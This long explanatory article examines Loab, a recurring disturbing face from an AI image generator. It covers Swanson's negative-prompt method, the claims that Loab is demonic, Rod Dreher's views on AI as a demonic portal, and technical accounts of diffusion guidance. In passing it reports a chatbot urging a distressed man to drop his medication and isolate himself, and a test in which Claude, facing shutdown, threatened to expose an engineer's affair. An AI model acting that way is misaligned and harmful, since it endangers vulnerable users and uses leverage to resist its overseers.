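# Rod Dreher, Loab and the claim that AI image generators produce demonic figures

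## What was Loab, and how was she found?

Loab is the name Steph Maj Swanson gave to a woman who kept turning up in pictures from an AI image generator, a program that makes pictures from text, other pictures, or both. She has long dark hair, sunken eyes and red patches on her cheeks, and many of the pictures are bloody. Swanson, an American-born artist and musician who lives in Sweden and publishes as Supercomposite, made the first of them in April 2022 and told the story in a Twitter thread on 6 September that year. Some readers called Loab a demon. The Christian writer Rod Dreher has argued for years that AI may be a channel for real demons. Whether a figure like Loab supports that view depends first on what Swanson typed and what the generator produced.

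Image generators were new to most people at the time. OpenAI launched DALL-E 2 in April 2022, and Craiyon, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion reached the public over the following months, according to *‘Haunted’ AI* (Pfefferkorn and Sunde, 2023), a study of the Loab affair. Few people who read Swanson's thread had used such a tool, let alone the obscure part of it that Swanson was exploring.

### How the tool took instructions

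An image generator is trained on a huge number of captioned pictures. From them it builds an internal numerical map, called the latent space, in which things it treats as similar lie close together. *Latent space*, an Aarhus University text on the term, describes the map as a statistical interpretation of the training material, not a copy of it. In Waite's interview *Loab* (2022), published by the magazine Dazed, Swanson explained that a prompt such as "Marlon Brando" in effect tells the program to move towards the part of the map where Brando-ness is.

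The term "latent space" covers the whole map, and an ordinary picture of a cat comes from it just as Loab does. Some of the coverage made it sound like a separate, hidden area. Verdict, a technology news site, described it as the place where an AI goes to imagine the opposites of things.

Users can give a prompt, or part of one, a weight that sets how much it influences the picture. Verdict's example, "cat::0.5, yarn::0.5", gives the cat and the yarn equal influence. A negative prompt weight, which Swanson's tool wrote as "::-1", is an instruction to make the picture as unlike the prompt as possible. Negative weights produced only the first few Loab pictures. Most came from image prompts, which are pictures that users give the program as material for a new one, with or without words and other pictures.

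### From Brando to Loab

Swanson wanted to explore parts of the map that might be anomalous, and told Waite that negative weights "can have very strange effects". The first prompt was "Brando::-1", the opposite of Marlon Brando. In an interview with the news agency AFP, carried by the Taipei Times (2024), Swanson recalled that it produced a logo with a city skyline and the nonsense lettering "DIGITA PNTICS", in green on black.

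Swanson then wondered whether the opposite of the logo would be Brando, and typed "DIGITA PNTICS skyline logo::-1". This prompt described the logo in words and did not include the picture, so the second step was not a strict reversal of the first. Instead of Brando, the program returned four pictures of what looked like the same older woman, "devastated-looking" in Swanson's phrase, against different backgrounds. One resembled an album cover, with a garbled title that seemed to read "Loab".

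The first picture in the thread shows Loab from the shoulders up, in a green top with a white pattern, in front of a blurred room with a floor lamp. Beside her is something like a deformed stuffed animal in a plaster cast. Pfefferkorn and Sunde see stubble on the lip and jaw and find the figure highly androgynous. They say that Swanson decided Loab was a woman and that the press repeated this without question.

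The first gory images appeared when Swanson began to combine pictures. A friend had made an image from a prompt that asked, among other things, for a "hyper compressed glass tunnel surrounded by angels" in the style of the film director Wes Anderson. Swanson gave the generator this image and a picture of Loab, with no text, and got scenes of mutilation. Swanson posted two of the bloodiest in the thread behind a warning and withheld others, including some that showed dismembered children.

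Swanson then tried what the thread calls cross-breeding, which meant combining a picture descended from Loab with an unrelated picture, combining the result with another, and so on, without reusing the original portrait. Loab remained recognisable through several such generations. The results include Loab as the video-game character Kirby and as a bee, and when Swanson added a text prompt for one of the blue-skinned Na'vi from the *Avatar* films, the red cheeks turned blue. Loab's persistence struck Swanson, who told Waite that such tools, given a photograph of a celebrity without a name, often return a distorted near-likeness, whereas Loab came back with the same cheeks, skin and expression most of the time.

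Swanson later combined images of Loab with three or four other pictures at once. Sometimes Loab disappeared from a line of images and returned a few generations later, which Swanson told AFP "was the spookiest."

By Swanson's own account, the pictures in which Loab reappeared were made, directly or indirectly, from earlier pictures of her, though the thread can give the impression that she was invading other people's pictures. Jackson Ryan of the technology site CNET, in an article that Fate Magazine reprinted as *AI Art Woman Haunting the Internet*, reported that typing "Loab" into a generator like Midjourney produced all sorts of images but never this woman. He thought her persistence made perfect sense, since Swanson kept using her image as raw material. The newsletter writer Max Read, in *Loab an AI horror story*, similarly doubted that anyone should be surprised when parts of a creepy-looking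 woman survive repeated blending with other things. This does not explain the gore or the first four portraits, which were made without any earlier picture of her.

Swanson's own explanation, given in the thread, was that the gore came from "some kind of emergent statistical accident" that left this woman next to macabre imagery on the program's map. In *She Looks Like a Nice Computer-Generated Lady Having Some Rough Times* (Tisdale, 2022), an interview for the site Distractify, Swanson said that faces are so common in pictures that the program could easily land on one when moving away from logos, and that Loab was a cluster of data it had accidentally grouped into a coherent new person. Swanson guessed that Loab's area was "next to some nasty stuff", but the thread includes no measurement of where on the map she sits or what lies around her.

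The thread nevertheless uses the language of ghost stories. Swanson introduces it as a true horror story and describes Loab as haunting every image she touches. Outside the thread, Swanson readily dropped this language, telling Waite that "Loab isn't really haunted, of course", and Tisdale that Loab looked like someone Swanson would want to befriend.

### The reception

The thread passed 44,000 likes within a day, according to Know Your Meme's *Loab AI Cryptid*, and had about 80,000 when Pfefferkorn and Sunde wrote their study. A Twitter user named Adam Kranz came up with the phrase "the first cryptid of the latent space", according to The Ghost in My Machine (2022), a blog about strange stories. A cryptid is a creature, such as Bigfoot, that people report seeing but scientists do not recognise. Swanson adopted the phrase at once, and PC Gamer used it in a headline on 7 September, *AI image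 generator births the horrific 'first cryptid of the latent space'*. New Scientist, Rolling Stone, Der Spiegel and the Australian broadcaster ABC ran pieces that autumn.

Pfefferkorn and Sunde collected the adjectives from this coverage, among them "nightmarish", "terrifying" and "demonic". They grant that the articles themselves were mostly more careful, and that the writers knew Loab was data. On Twitter the tone was often playful. People pasted the thread's opening lines over unrelated pictures as a joke, and Ryan found people calling Loab both a "demon" and "a queer icon". In *Loab is ‘an emergent island in the latent space’*, Schroeder describes Swanson at the time as assuring people that Loab was no demon, and as rather amused to have set off "a satanic panic about AI".

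Swanson's thread had described the marks on Loab's cheeks as rosacea, a common skin condition that reddens the face, though with a question mark after the word. One critic on Twitter accused Swanson of "stigmatizing disability". Another thought the link between this face and horror reflected how people treat those they find unattractive. Smithsonian Magazine's *Who Is the Woman Haunting A.I.-Generated Art?* (2022) relays both complaints from Rolling Stone, along with Swanson's reply. Swanson said people were right to criticise the AI because it had made an association it should not have, but objected to those who mocked the first portraits as if they were horrifying in themselves: "She looks like an average person to me, just really sad."

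The reply is fair about the portraits, but it attributes the association entirely to the software, even though Swanson introduced the face to the public with the words "horror story". Pfefferkorn and Sunde also blame the press, which they say lapsed into the old stereotype of the grotesque older woman.

### What outsiders could not check

Swanson has never said which generator produced Loab, and has given slightly different reasons for this. Swanson told CNET that the aim was to avoid advertising the tool or starting a trend of making gore with it. Vice's *Why Does This Horrifying Woman Keep Appearing in AI-Generated Images?* quotes Swanson as declining to "confirm or deny" a model "for various reasons". In the AFP interview, Swanson worried that naming the model would draw attention away from the art and towards the model's makers, and look like marketing. Verdict reports Swanson's explanation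 that it was a custom tool, similar to DALL-E but not DALL-E, a detail that does not appear in the thread.

Without the software's name, nobody else can run the two prompts and see what appears. Even with the name, the method might no longer work. Swanson told CNET that the software had changed since April and the exact technique was no longer possible, though there were ways around this.

Swanson told Vice that Loab "exists in multiple image-generation AI models", but the thread does not show that negative prompts lead to the same face in unrelated systems. The only other tool named there is a version of Stable Diffusion, then a few days old, that accepted image prompts. Swanson reported that this version recognised Loab very consistently, but that tested how well the program copies a portrait it is given, not whether it would have produced her without one. The abstract of Swanson's December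 2023 talk, *What I Learned from Loab*, makes the stronger claim that Loab arises in "certain" models and that negatively weighted prompts lead to her, but it does not name the models either.

By Swanson's count, at least a thousand pictures had some Loab in them, but the public saw only the ones Swanson chose. Ryan suggested that many of the others might have been much cheerier and not suited the thread. Swanson also held back the worst ones. Much of the story's force depends on how often a harmless picture mixed with Loab turned violent, but there is no figure for this, and the descriptions differ widely. Vice understood Swanson to claim that it happened almost universally, while Swanson told Waite that it was "not uncommon".

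Read picked the most Loab-like pictures for the newsletter, but pointed out that the thread also contains many unsettling pictures whose figures do not look much like her. Read attributed some of the apparent likeness to wishful pattern-matching by the audience.

People began asking almost immediately whether Loab was a creepypasta, a horror story that circulates online and is usually presented as true. Another Twitter user, ai_curio, claimed to have been around when Loab first appeared and insisted that she was a real anomaly. Swanson accepted the label, telling CNET "It's a creepypasta since I embellished the creepiness", but added that the process and the phenomena were accurately described. In The Mary Sue's *Meet Supercomposite, Creator of The AI Demon Loab*, Swanson said that the pictures in the main part of the story had not been touched up, but admitted to removing extra limbs and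 correcting colours in other work. Swanson also denied to AFP having invented Loab or altered her by hand. According to PetaPixel's *AI Image Pioneer Behind Infamous ‘Loab’ Character Quits Industry* (2024), Swanson took the accusation as a compliment because it showed that people were engaging with the work.

The folklorist John Priegnitz left open whether Loab was a hoax. His *The Ghost in the Machine* counts vague origins among the marks of a contemporary legend and finds them in Loab's story. (He also dates the first Twitter posts to April 2022, but they are from September, and only Swanson dates the pictures to April.) Outright fabrication seems unlikely, because the steps Swanson describes are ordinary uses of such a tool and the account has stayed much the same from one interview to the next. Still, Swanson has admitted embellishing the story, and is the only detailed source for the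 two prompts, the four portraits and all the images made from them.

Little new information has come out since. By the time of the AFP interview, published in January 2024, Swanson had stopped making AI images, felt burned out and was writing a screenplay. An April 2026 copy of Swanson's website, Supercomposite Images, offers Loab leggings and scarves. It also lists talks up to January 2026 and a group exhibition in Switzerland on spirit photography and "the Ghosts of the Algorithm". The website copy does not name the image generator Swanson used.

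## What has Rod Dreher said about Loab and about demons in AI?

Rod Dreher is a conservative journalist from Louisiana who lives in Budapest and belongs to the Eastern Orthodox Church. In his best-known book, *The Benedict Option* (2017), he asked Christians to form close communities that could keep their faith alive in a hostile culture. *Living in Wonder* (2024) is about miracles, demons, UFOs and the need to recover a sense of the supernatural.

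There is no known statement by Dreher about Loab. He publishes at least five Substack entries a week, according to *American Demons*, an interview with him (Oppenheimer, 2024), so he may have mentioned her in passing. Unless such a remark is found, there is no basis for attributing any view of her to him.

Dreher endorsed a book that mentions Loab, Davidson's *Pagan America*. An excerpt from it, *Hell Is Empty and All the Bots Are Here* (Davidson, 2024), lists "the persistent appearance of the demonic Loab images in one AI" among the signs of something demonic at work in AI systems. Dreher called the book "electrifying" and "fact-filled", but he was writing about the decline of American Christianity and mentioned neither AI nor Loab. His endorsement is poor evidence of what he thinks about Loab, because he was praising the whole book and the remark about Loab is only half a sentence. Mere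 Orthodoxy's *AI and the Forces of Darkness*, another Christian essay that discusses Loab, does not mention Dreher.

### Minds without bodies

Dreher's worry about AI follows from his wider claim that the modern West is disenchanted. Christianity Today's *Make Christianity Spooky Again* (2024) quotes his definition of disenchantment as "the evaporation of a sense of the supernatural within the world". He believes that miracles, angels and demons never went away, but that Western Christians lost the ability to see them, which prayer, worship and beauty can restore. He told Oppenheimer that there are also dangerous false forms of enchantment, which come through the occult, psychedelic drugs and technology.

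Dreher believes that demons are persons. *Rod Dreher's Demons* (Worth, 2026), a profile in The Atlantic, quotes him as calling them "discarnate beings—fallen angels—who are vastly more intelligent than mortals" ("discarnate" means without a body). He also thinks that demonic activity has grown as faith has receded and interest in the occult and pornography has increased. In his Substack reply, *The Atlantic Profiles Your Working Boy*, Dreher reprinted this passage along with Worth's remark that he often speaks of AI as a portal to the demonic, and commented, "All true". *Living in Wonder* (West, 2026), a summary of Dreher's book of the same name, says that demons try to drive people away from Jesus.

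Dreher says demons can harm people without possessing them. He told Oppenheimer he had learned from his research on exorcists that evil spirits can attach themselves to psychological wounds, like infections that never heal. He believes this happened to him. In September 2024 his confessor, an Orthodox priest and trained exorcist, prayed over him for twenty minutes in Chicago. Dreher felt nothing at the time, but he woke the next morning without the depression he had struggled with for years, and six weeks later it had not returned.

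He added that he had not been possessed and that he thinks mental illness rarely has a demonic cause. One man's recovery, six weeks on, cannot show whether a spirit had left him or the prayer helped in some other way. But it helps explain why he takes seriously the idea that a spirit could use a chatbot to influence someone who is already lonely or distressed.

### The Ouija board comparison

First Things' *Demons and ChatGPT* quotes Dreher calling chatbots "high-tech Ouija boards". Ouija players rest their fingers on a pointer, which moves around a board printed with letters and spells out answers. Believers attribute the answers to spirits, not to the board itself.

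Likewise, someone who accepts the comparison need only believe that a spirit can influence the chatbot's replies and that the user may trust them. They do not have to believe that the software is conscious or that its makers meant to summon anything. The comparison does not explain how a spirit would influence a computer program, whereas a Ouija board at least has human hands on the pointer.

First Things uses the phrase more mildly, to describe how people treat chatbots as go-betweens to a spirit world. It says nobody can tell in any given case whether demons are behind the chatbots.

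Dreher's known examples are all conversations in which a person asks and a machine answers. Swanson's image generator returned pictures rather than answers, so Loab fits the comparison less well than a chatbot does. A believer could still treat the pictures as signs, but that would extend Dreher's argument, and he is not on record as doing so.

### The boy and the simulated world

In 2023 Dreher looked into a YouTube video about a father whose son had supposedly talked to a demon through a chatbot. According to RealClearReligion's *Is AI Demonic?* (2025), the boy asked the chatbot whether it was a disembodied spirit. It eventually replied that it was a demon and that its father was Satan, but told him not to worry because it was a nice demon.

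Davidson's book apparently tells the same story, and Patheos' *Are Demons Using AI?* repeats the details. The thirteen-year-old boy was playing with a chatbot designed to respond like different celebrities. According to its replies, it was a bodiless being, thousands of years old and not created by humans, that enjoyed speaking with people through AI. The replies also included promises not to lie to him, torture him or kill him, and insistent requests for information about him. Every sentence ended in smiley faces.

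This is weak evidence for a demon. The program was designed to play characters, and according to RealClearReligion, the boy himself asked about disembodied spirits. Patheos is open to a demonic explanation but concedes that the boy's prompts may have drawn out the replies and that little is known about what he typed. A full transcript would show how far he led the conversation.

The other case is more serious because a man came to harm. *Are there really demons in the machine?* (Brown, 2025), a Church Times column, describes how Dreher took up a New York Times report by the technology journalist Kashmir Hill in June 2025. A man named Torres, who had just been through a bad break-up, asked ChatGPT whether the world was a simulation, as in *The Matrix*. The chatbot replied that the world had been built to contain him and that he was waking up. It told him to stop taking his sleeping pills and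 anti-anxiety medication, take more ketamine and have as little contact with people as possible, and he obeyed.

Torres began to doubt the chatbot only when it told him he could jump off a high building and fly if he truly believed he could. It then admitted to lying and suggested he contact the media. He still believed he was in touch with a sentient AI.

Dreher compared the story to C. S. Lewis's novel *That Hideous Strength*, in which scientists treat the disembodied head of a Professor Alcasan as a source of wisdom, although it is "a portal of the demonic". He wrote that this is what AI "might be, at least in part". The novel fits his argument better than the Ouija board does, because Lewis's scientists think they are dealing with science and would never knowingly try to contact spirits.

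(Brown also credits Dreher with an interview in which a mother of two said she was "discovering interdimensional communication". The words are probably Hill's, from the same Times report.)

Brown saw "a quality of malevolence" in what happened to Torres, and understood why people would attribute it to a disembodied person. But he pointed out that chatbot makers design their products to flatter users and keep them talking. That could explain much of the story, since Torres brought up the simulation first and ChatGPT elaborated on it.

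When Oppenheimer asked how he decides which strange stories to believe, Dreher said that he had left out of *Living in Wonder* people whose accounts did not ring true, and that people he knew had vouched for most of those he included. He questions his own spiritual experiences at first, because he thinks accepting a false one is riskier than rejecting a true one. He admitted that much of this is intuition, that in the end he "had to make a guess", and that he is probably wrong about some of the people.

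These precautions are sensible, but they work best on people he can meet, and he learned of the chatbot stories from a video and a newspaper. The hardest part of those stories to judge is a computer program's output, and a good sense of when people are deceiving themselves is of limited use for that.

### "Aliens and the Sacred Machine"

Chapter 6 of *Living in Wonder* discusses aliens. According to Religion News Service's *Rod Dreher's 'Living in Wonder' is a cry for mystery* (2025), Dreher draws on the scientist Jacques Vallée and the Orthodox priest Seraphim Rose to argue that aliens are malicious beings who want to enslave and destroy humanity. Kirkus Reviews describes Dreher's aliens as demons and quotes a religious scholar's prediction from the book that the occupants of UFOs will be "at the bottom of a new religion", suggesting that part of the danger is that people will worship them.

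Reviewers wrote much less about the machine. The connection is clearer in *UFOs and Aliens Are (Probably) Not What You Think*, Dreher's interview in The European Conservative with Diana Walsh Pasulka, who studies UFO belief as a religious phenomenon. They discuss a new kind of religion growing up around aliens, AI and other advanced technology. Dreher told her he had thought UFOs were for "weirdos" until a journalist friend urged him to read her book *American Cosmic*. The book gave him a mild case of what Pasulka calls "epistemological shock", the jolt people feel when they stop being sceptical about such things.

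If that is the link, aliens and AI have a similar role in Dreher's thinking. Both look like intelligences greater than ours, and people who have lost their old religion may turn to either for guidance, whether or not a demon is behind it.

In his Christianity Today review of the book, the theologian Brad East readily believes Dreher's stories of miracles but thinks Dreher "begins to lose his moorings" on aliens, the government and Silicon Valley. East finds him too confident, too deferential to insiders and too quick to explain what "they" are up to. He thinks Christians should respond to claims about aliens, unlike those about angels, by doubting first and then verifying. East's objection does not depend on rejecting the supernatural, so Dreher cannot answer it by calling his critics materialists.

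Dreher also argues against AI without invoking spirits. He told Oppenheimer that he sees no greater danger than "the surrender of our humanity to technology, specifically to AI", and that most people belong to a cult of progress and believe they are their own gods. He pointed to the Holocaust, in which a technologically advanced nation used its science for mass murder. He asked what would prevent new Holocausts once most people had forgotten the Bible's teaching that people are made in God's image and are capable of great evil.

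### Could be, and even if not

Worth, a liberal who is not religious, spent five days with Dreher in France. By the end he suspected that Dreher's talk of demons was "partly a metaphor" for the psychological troubles of the present day. First Things' *Ready for Weirdness*, an earlier review of *Living in Wonder*, left open whether the demonic is a product of cultural decay or whether "there are literal demons messing with us".

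Dreher wrote that he "absolutely" believes in demons. On first reading he thought Worth had got this wrong, but on second reading he found it plausible. He said AI "could be — could be — a vector for literal demons". Even if it is not, in his view, it will work "metaphorically as a discarnate intelligence", which people will come to treat as a kind of god or demon.

The reply makes two claims that need different evidence. The literal claim is that real demons may be reaching people through AI. Dreher presents this as a possibility, and he repeats "could be" so that readers notice the hedge. He also hedged in 2025, with "might be" and "at least in part". RealClearReligion drops the qualification when it says he argues that chatbots are a conduit to "the very real manifestation of demons". Dreher is partly responsible for such summaries, since he did not correct Worth's line about AI as a portal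 to the demonic.

The weaker claim would be true if people obeyed, worshipped or feared AI as though it were a powerful spirit, even if only software produced the replies, so an atheist could accept it. Torres is a fair example, because he changed his medication and withdrew from his friends on a chatbot's instructions. His case is much weaker evidence for the literal claim, which also needs some reason to think that a demon was involved.

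Even Dreher's weaker claim, that "we" will come to treat AI this way, is about a whole society, and a newspaper report on a few troubled users cannot establish it. The people who called Loab a demon are at most further examples, and some of them were joking.

Later in the same post Dreher returned to the dangers of AI, without mentioning demons. He copied a viral list of safety incidents, including a test in which Anthropic's model Claude, told that it was about to be shut down, threatened to reveal an engineer's affair. He assured readers that the list was accurate, saying that Grok, another chatbot, had confirmed it. Then he quoted a New Yorker article in which researchers admit that they are building AI "because we can", and added: "Maybe one day those will be the famous last words of civilization."

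## How could an image generator keep producing the same disturbing woman?

The same woman, Loab, kept reappearing, and many of the pictures of her were gruesome. These two facts may need separate explanations, but both depend on how an image generator makes a picture and how a negative prompt affects it.

### From noise to a picture

Most of the image generators that became popular in 2022 were diffusion models. To train one, engineers add random noise, like static on an old television, to captioned pictures, and the program learns to estimate the noise. Once trained, it can start from noise alone, estimate the noise, remove a little of it and repeat, often about fifty times, until a clear picture is left. Coldewey (2022), in *A terrifying AI-generated woman is lurking in the abyss of latent space*, stressed that the generator made each picture of Loab afresh and did not retrieve them from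 a set stored in the software.

*Latent Space Degeneracy in Diffusion Model* (2025) reports that the same model and prompt can produce drastically different pictures from different random starting noise. This makes it more surprising that Swanson's second prompt returned four pictures of what looked like one woman, and that, as Coldewey reports, she appeared again each time Swanson reused the prompt.

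The prompt has its effect through guidance. At every step the program makes two estimates of the noise, one with the prompt and one without, and combines them:

guided = unprompted + w × (prompted − unprompted)

Engineers leave out the caption in about a tenth of the training examples so that the program can make estimates both with and without a prompt, as Desai and Vasconcelos (2024) explain in *Improving image synthesis with diffusion-negative sampling*. The number w sets the strength of the prompt. Suppose that for one of the many numbers in the picture, the unprompted estimate is 10 and the estimate for "Marlon Brando" is 12. With w at 7.5, a common setting, the program uses 25, which exaggerates the prompt's effect. With w at −1, it uses 8, which is on the opposite side of the unprompted estimate from 12.

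A negative w therefore pushes the picture away from Brando at every step, but not towards any other particular subject. The unprompted estimate still steers the result towards something that looks like a picture, and its subject depends on the starting noise and the training material.

People usually combine a negative prompt with a positive one. *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models* (Koulischer, Deleu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of asking for a gentleman without a mustache, which almost always produces a mustache. The remedy is to type "a mustache" in a separate box for unwanted things. In the usual implementation, which *VSF* (2025) sets out, the estimate for the unwanted thing replaces the unprompted estimate in the formula. If the user leaves the positive prompt empty, this is equivalent to the original formula with a negative w, so a strength of 7.5 becomes a w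 of −6.5.

Swanson's two prompts had only a negative part. But Swanson has not disclosed the tool, which may have handled weights differently, so "::-1" in a prompt does not necessarily mean that w was −1.

### The opposite of an opposite

Swanson wondered whether the opposite of the logo would be Brando. A simple example shows why it might not be. Imagine a program that has only three pictures, arranged on a circle with Brando at 0°, the logo at 150° and the woman at 310°. The point opposite Brando is at 180°. The logo is 30° from that point and the woman is 130° from it, so the program returns the logo, the nearer picture. The point opposite the logo is at 330°. The woman is 20° from that point and Brando is 30° from it, so the program returns the woman.

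The logo was the nearest picture to Brando's opposite, but it was 30° off. The logo's own opposite was therefore 30° from Brando, and the woman was closer to it than he was. If she had been at 290°, she would have been 40° from that target, and the result would have been Brando.

Desai and Vasconcelos tried something similar with a real generator, Stable Diffusion. They gave it only a negative prompt, to see what it would produce as the opposite. When the negative prompt described a woman in a black dress on a red carpet, the generator produced a white house with a garage and a front lawn, which few people would call the opposite.

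They also tried the reverse, describing the "opposite" picture in words and using that description as a negative prompt. In the examples they show, the resulting pictures matched the original request, so it was reasonable for Swanson to look for Brando. But they chose requests that Stable Diffusion already handled well, and they described the whole picture, whereas Swanson's short description of the logo left out its colours.

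### Few places to end up

Read described a negative prompt as an instruction to find the point on the map farthest from the prompt. He cited an argument by Matthew Skala, a computer science PhD, that many starting points share the same few farthest points. In a straight corridor, for example, the farthest spot from wherever you stand is one of the two ends. *The Helens of Baskerville*, a blog post about Skala's argument, uses the example of an oval, where the farthest points cluster at the tips.

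The post notes that this does not work on a sphere, where every point has its own opposite. That exception may matter for image generators. Many use CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with captions, and Pfefferkorn and Sunde report that Aditya Ramesh, whom they name as one of CLIP's creators, describes its latent space as a globe. Even so, different prompts can produce the same result if the pictures are spread unevenly. Every point on the toy circle has an exact opposite, yet any negative prompt from 255° through 0° to 50°, about 43% of the circle, returns the logo.

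Swanson gave Coldewey a similar explanation, comparing the program to someone who runs away from logos, reaches the faces and keeps going. Swanson said, "Loab is the last face you see before you fall off the edge."

Koulischer and colleagues found a flaw in guidance that resembles Swanson's runner, although guidance does not search for a farthest point. The push away from an unwanted thing should fade once the picture no longer resembles it. In ordinary negative prompting, the push tends to grow with distance, so a picture that looks nothing like a logo still gets a strong push away from logos. Negative prompting failed completely in a simple one-dimensional test, but they caution that it may fail less badly in spaces with many dimensions, such as those of real image generators.

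In *Asymptotically Exact Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models via Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, Takagi and Sugiyama (2026) ran a test closer to Skala's idea. They arranged twelve clusters of points roughly in a ring and used negative guidance to steer samples away from three. Ideally, the 1,024 samples would have spread over the other nine. With w at −1, the average probability that a sample belonged to a forbidden cluster fell from 25.3% to 1.8%, but the samples crowded into a few of the permitted clusters. Their distance from the correct spread averaged 20.5 over 50 trials, compared with 3.6 without guidance and 1.5 for an ideal sampler.

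If Swanson's tool worked this way, a strong negative prompt could have reduced the variety that different starting noise normally gives, which would help explain why the four portraits were similar. A strong negative prompt might also help explain why they were off-putting. When Takagi and Sugiyama used ordinary negative guidance to remove Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion's paintings of a café, it worked only at settings where the pictures scored above 80 on a standard measure of difference from a set of suitable pictures. Pictures made with their own method scored 28.1. Pictures that differ so much from normal ones may well be distorted, and a slightly distorted face is often unsettling.

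There is still little evidence that Loab herself is a common endpoint. Donald Watts, a reader of the blog post, pointed out that she came from one particular negative prompt, not many. The only other negative prompt in the story, "Brando::-1", led to a logo. In a passage that Read quotes, Skala also acknowledged that his argument does not explain why the endpoint would be Loab or why she is so unpleasant, except that "she/it has to look like *something*".

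Read suggested that if developers tune a generator to make attractive pictures, the places farthest from most prompts may hold the unattractive ones. That is plausible, but purely negative prompts also produced a company logo and a house with a lawn, neither of which is horrifying.

### Crungus, Miss Journey and the lighthouses

Loab was not the first recurring figure. Earlier in 2022, the comedian Guy Kelly typed the made-up word "Crungus" into Craiyon and got pictures of a monster. According to Analytics Insight, he was looking for invented words that would still produce a clear image. Users of another generator, Midjourney, kept getting images of a woman they called "Miss Journey". *Why Does AI Keep Generating Images Of This (Slightly Terrifying) Woman?* (Felton, 2022) describes her as less horrifying than Loab.

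The invented word "Crungus" produced a monster without a negative prompt, perhaps because it sounds like a monster's name. Coldewey recalls a similar case in which a nonsense phrase made DALL-E draw birds, apparently because its first word looked like a scientific name. Miss Journey shows that a face can recur without being frightening. Neither Crungus nor Miss Journey explains Loab, but they make it less surprising that a generator would keep producing the same figure.

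Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute in London thinks the Crungus and Loab pictures show the limitations of image generators. She rejected the joke that the pictures' consistency proved both were real, and said "the real explanations may be a bit more boring." In these remarks, which Analytics Insight relays from New Scientist, she does not say which limitation produced Loab.

One possible explanation is that image generators tend to repeat common motifs. In *ACVA-Bench* (2026), a test of how image generators depict abstract ideas, three pictures of marriage by GPT-Image-2 repeated the same rings and hearts, and three of freedom repeated open arms or released birds. Other generators depicted these ideas differently. *Understanding Design Fixation in Generative AI* (2025) found that Midjourney often defaulted to a conventional office chair for both simple and complicated requests. When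 one person asked for a chair with a neck brace, Midjourney could not draw the brace properly.

The largest of these experiments worked like a visual game of telephone. In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs* (2025), Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau had Stable Diffusion XL make a picture from a prompt. A second program, LLaVA, described the picture in no more than 50 words, and that description became the next prompt. They ran 100 very different prompts at seven randomness settings, for 100 rounds each. One of these 700 runs began with a prime minister studying strategy documents, passed through a library and ended in a luxurious red room.

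The final descriptions fell into about twelve groups, including stormy lighthouses, Gothic cathedrals and palatial interiors. Twelve is an estimate, and the same method found 14 to 20 groups when applied to each setting separately. The convergence also appeared when the researchers paired four image generators with four describing programs, in 40 runs per pair. In Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them, AIs veer towards the generic*, Hintze largely blames the training material, whose common denominator is "what we take pictures of". But in loops of up to 1,000 rounds, some motifs abruptly gave way to others after several hundred.

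Such loops settle quickly. *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026) describes some that started from photographs of faces showing different emotions. From the second round on, consecutive pictures generally had a similarity above 0.75, where 1 is a perfect match.

This research suggests that recurrence is ordinary, but the experiments only loosely match Loab's case. All the loops passed through a written description, whereas Swanson mostly gave the generator pictures. That difference could matter, because in the experiment by Hintze and colleagues the choice of describing program explained 13.6% of the variation in how much the content changed from round to round, while the choice of image generator explained only 0.2%. The loops also ended in bland images, and a pull towards what people photograph most often would more likely produce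 a lighthouse than a mutilated child.

### Where the gore could have come from

Swanson guessed that Loab lay near macabre imagery on the program's map. That would make sense if the generator had learned to associate faces like hers with horror, perhaps because many of the haggard, staring women in its training material came from horror films. A picture of Loab, used as a prompt without any text, could then produce gory images. Swanson suggested to PC Gamer that several generators might share the pattern, either because they all use CLIP or because of a quirk in a dataset.

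The red cheeks may have contributed. Coldewey described them as "bloody, cut, or unhealthily red", and a generator might also interpret the red patches as blood and add more.

This would explain the violence in the first combined pictures, but not why a negative prompt about a logo produced such a face. No one has shown that the association exists in Swanson's tool, either. One could test it by combining the same picture of the angel tunnel with portraits of other people, some sad and some cheerful, and counting how often the result was violent. Swanson's thread doesn't include such a comparison.

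### Breeding and choosing

After the first portraits, Loab persisted largely because pictures of her were used as prompts for new ones. Generators that accept image prompts convert a picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that gives its position on the map. Swanson described this to Coldewey as turning the picture into a directional arrow, just like a text prompt. When a picture is combined with another prompt, the new picture takes features from both. If a source picture contains gore, the new one can contain it too.

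Simple mixing should dilute Loab's features over time, though. If each new picture took half its features from each parent, and only one parent descended from Loab, her share would be a half in the first generation, a quarter in the second and an eighth in the third. Her share would stop shrinking if both parents descended from her, and her features might then reappear after a few generations in which they weren't visible. Swanson combined so many of these pictures that this may have happened often, but no full family tree is available to check.

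Another explanation, from Swanson, is that Loab is so far from other concepts that it is hard to get out of her area. Watts suspected that the figure was "unusually overfit", meaning that the program had learned some of its training pictures too closely and was reproducing them. If so, there might be an original photograph or painting of someone very like Loab, but Swanson told Coldewey there was no sign that she was based on a particular artist or work.

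Swanson's choices of which pictures to show and which to combine would have strengthened the effect. If only one in ten of the thousand or so pictures turned violent, there would still be about a hundred violent ones to show. The choice of which to combine matters even more, because each time Swanson used the most Loab-like picture for the next combination, the resulting pictures became more likely to resemble Loab, much as a breeder can fix a trait in a line of dogs.

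Selection cannot explain everything, because the generator had to produce the gore before Swanson could choose it, and by Swanson's account the first four portraits appeared together. But the thread does not include the number of other negative prompts Swanson tried. If there were dozens, a strange face from one of them would be much less surprising.

The most likely account combines several of these explanations. Negative guidance could have produced an odd face with little variation, a learned association could have added the gore, and breeding and selection could have preserved both. But nobody can establish which of them apply to Loab without the model, its settings and the full set of pictures. With the model and settings, researchers could run "DIGITA PNTICS skyline logo::-1" from a thousand random starts and count how often she appeared. The full set of pictures, including the failures,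 would show how often she disappeared and how many of the images bred from hers were harmless.

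## Does a technical explanation rule out a demonic one?

Even if researchers had the model, its settings and every picture, they could not prove that no demon helped produce Loab. They could show, at most, that the program's ordinary workings were enough to produce her. Whether that should satisfy someone who believes in demons depends on what they think the pictures are evidence of.

### Who called Loab a demon

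Thirteen hours after Swanson posted the thread, a Twitter user wrote, without naming anyone, that "people unironically believe she's a demon" (quoted in Christ Over All's *Viral “AI Demon” Says More about Ourselves Than Anything Else*). Writers who took up the idea in print tended to hedge it, or had the facts wrong.

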